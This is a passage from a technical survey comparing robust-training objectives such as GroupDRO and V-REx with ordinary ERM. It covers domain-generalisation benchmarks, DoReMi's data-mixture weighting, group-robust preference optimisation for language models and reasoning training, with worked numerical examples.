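Camelyon17 is the only one of the three with a figure for V-REx, and its results are too noisy to show whether V-REx differs from ERM. The standard deviation is 8.3 points for V-REx and 7.2 for ERM, so even with ten runs of each, a difference of less than about seven points could easily be chance. Pretraining raised ERM's accuracy by 13 points and reduced its standard deviation to 2.1. If the multi-expert model also started from pretrained weights, it should be compared with pretrained ERM, which reduces its advantage from 17 points to 3.6.

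### Larger pretrained models

The DomainBed figures for GroupDRO and V-REx were measured with ResNet-50, which is older than the networks in current vision models. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) lists them next to results for ViT-B/16, a newer image network. With ResNet-50, average accuracy across the five datasets is 63.9% for ERM, 61.9% for V-REx and 60.7% for GroupDRO. With ViT-B/16, ERM averages 72.2%. Changing the network thus raises ERM's accuracy by more than eight points, while the choice of objective changes ResNet-50's accuracy by about three at most.

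Some of the older datasets have become too easy to be useful for comparing methods. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier on features from a large pretrained model, with domain information added, averages 98.6% accuracy on PACS. Terra Incognita is still hard enough for comparisons, since ERM with ViT-B/16 gets only 52.3% there.

Recent tables often reuse old GroupDRO results instead of training it again, so they don't necessarily show how the method performs now. For example, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) takes its PACS and VLCS results for GroupDRO and ERM from the DomainBed paper.

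A newer benchmark repeats the DomainBed comparison for models that combine video, sound and other signals. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* and conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. That holds for their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method reaches 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not for motor fault diagnosis, where the best method reaches 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. Rankings did not carry over between tasks, and one of the strongest methods for recognising actions came last on motor faults. The nine methods include neither GroupDRO nor V-REx, but the changes in ranking are a reason not to choose either of them based on a single benchmark.

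### Choosing the data for a language model

In language-model training, GroupDRO has also been used to decide how much of the pretraining text should come from each source, such as web pages, books, encyclopedias and computer code. Tuning these proportions on the tasks the model will later perform takes a lot of compute. *DoReMi* (2023) instead sets them with two small training runs and no target task.

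The method combines GroupDRO with excess loss. *HAR-DoReMi* (2025), which adapts it to data from motion sensors, summarises the procedure and gives the model sizes:

1. Train a small reference model with 280 million parameters.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the *proxy*, with GroupDRO. The groups are the kinds of text, and the quantity that drives their weights is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss.
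3. Average the weights over the whole of the proxy's training.
4. Use these averages as the proportions of the training data for the full model, which has 8 billion parameters and trains in the ordinary way.

As in minimax excess risk, subtracting the reference model's loss keeps text from gaining weight just because it is hard to predict. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 1.0 on code and 3.0 on forum posts, and the proxy model has losses of 1.4 and 3.1. GroupDRO on the raw losses would shift weight to the forum posts, where the proxy already does almost as well as the reference model. The excess losses are 0.4 for code and 0.1 for forum posts, so using them shifts weight to code. A variance penalty would also need to use excess losses instead of raw ones.

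DoReMi uses a single reference model for all kinds of text. The excess loss therefore measures how much worse the proxy does than another small model, which may have learned some kinds of text badly. If both models are equally poor at mathematics, the excess loss there is zero, and mathematics gets no extra weight.

The large model trains on a fixed data mixture, without a worst-case objective. The method therefore assumes that proportions suited to a model with 280 million parameters also suit one almost thirty times as large.

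*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) finds that DoReMi's weights can oscillate strongly. The proxy trains on each batch once, and the loss on a kind of text varies from batch to batch, so the weights reflect chance as well as real differences. Averaging the weights smooths out the oscillation, but the proxy may have to process a large part of the corpus before the average settles, which takes a lot of compute. The paper proposes a rival method, which is an incentive to stress the problem, but the convergence guarantees for GroupDRO also suggest slow progress.

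### Training on the preferences of different groups

Developers also train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If most of the people share one set of preferences, ordinary training fits the majority. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-group objective to this stage. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method.)

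It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate model to score answers. For a prompt x, let h(y) be the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to give answer y than it was before this training. If a person preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ(β[h(y₁) − h(y₂)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

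The group version adds the person's group to the prompt and minimises the largest of the groups' average losses instead of the average over all comparisons. The paper proves convergence for certain losses and extends the approach to another method of the same family. In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences with publicly available language models, the group version improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the differences in loss between groups, compared with training that ignored the worst case.

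Unequal noise is a particular concern here because some groups agree among themselves more than others. Suppose that in each comparison 90% of group A prefer the same answer, but only 60% of group B do. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.69 on both groups. No model can get the average loss below 0.33 for A or below 0.67 for B, so the largest loss cannot fall below 0.67. Once A's loss reaches 0.67, lowering it further does not improve the worst-group objective. The model may then give A's preferred answer a predicted chance of only 51%, although 90% of the group prefer it.

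Two features of the method reduce this problem. The algorithm never reduces a group's weight to zero, so A's comparisons still have some influence. And because the prompt names the group, the model can learn different answers for A and B without raising one group's loss to lower the other's. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss, as in minimax excess risk, would address the cause more directly, but it requires an estimate of the disagreement within each group.

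Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems faces a similar difficulty when the groups are types of task instead of people. The 2026 work on GroupDRO for language-model reasoning regroups problems by how often the current model solves them and directs training towards the hard ones. This helps if the model can learn to solve them. But problems that have wrong reference answers or are far beyond the model's ability stay in the hardest group and keep getting extra weight, as mislabelled examples do under CVaR.
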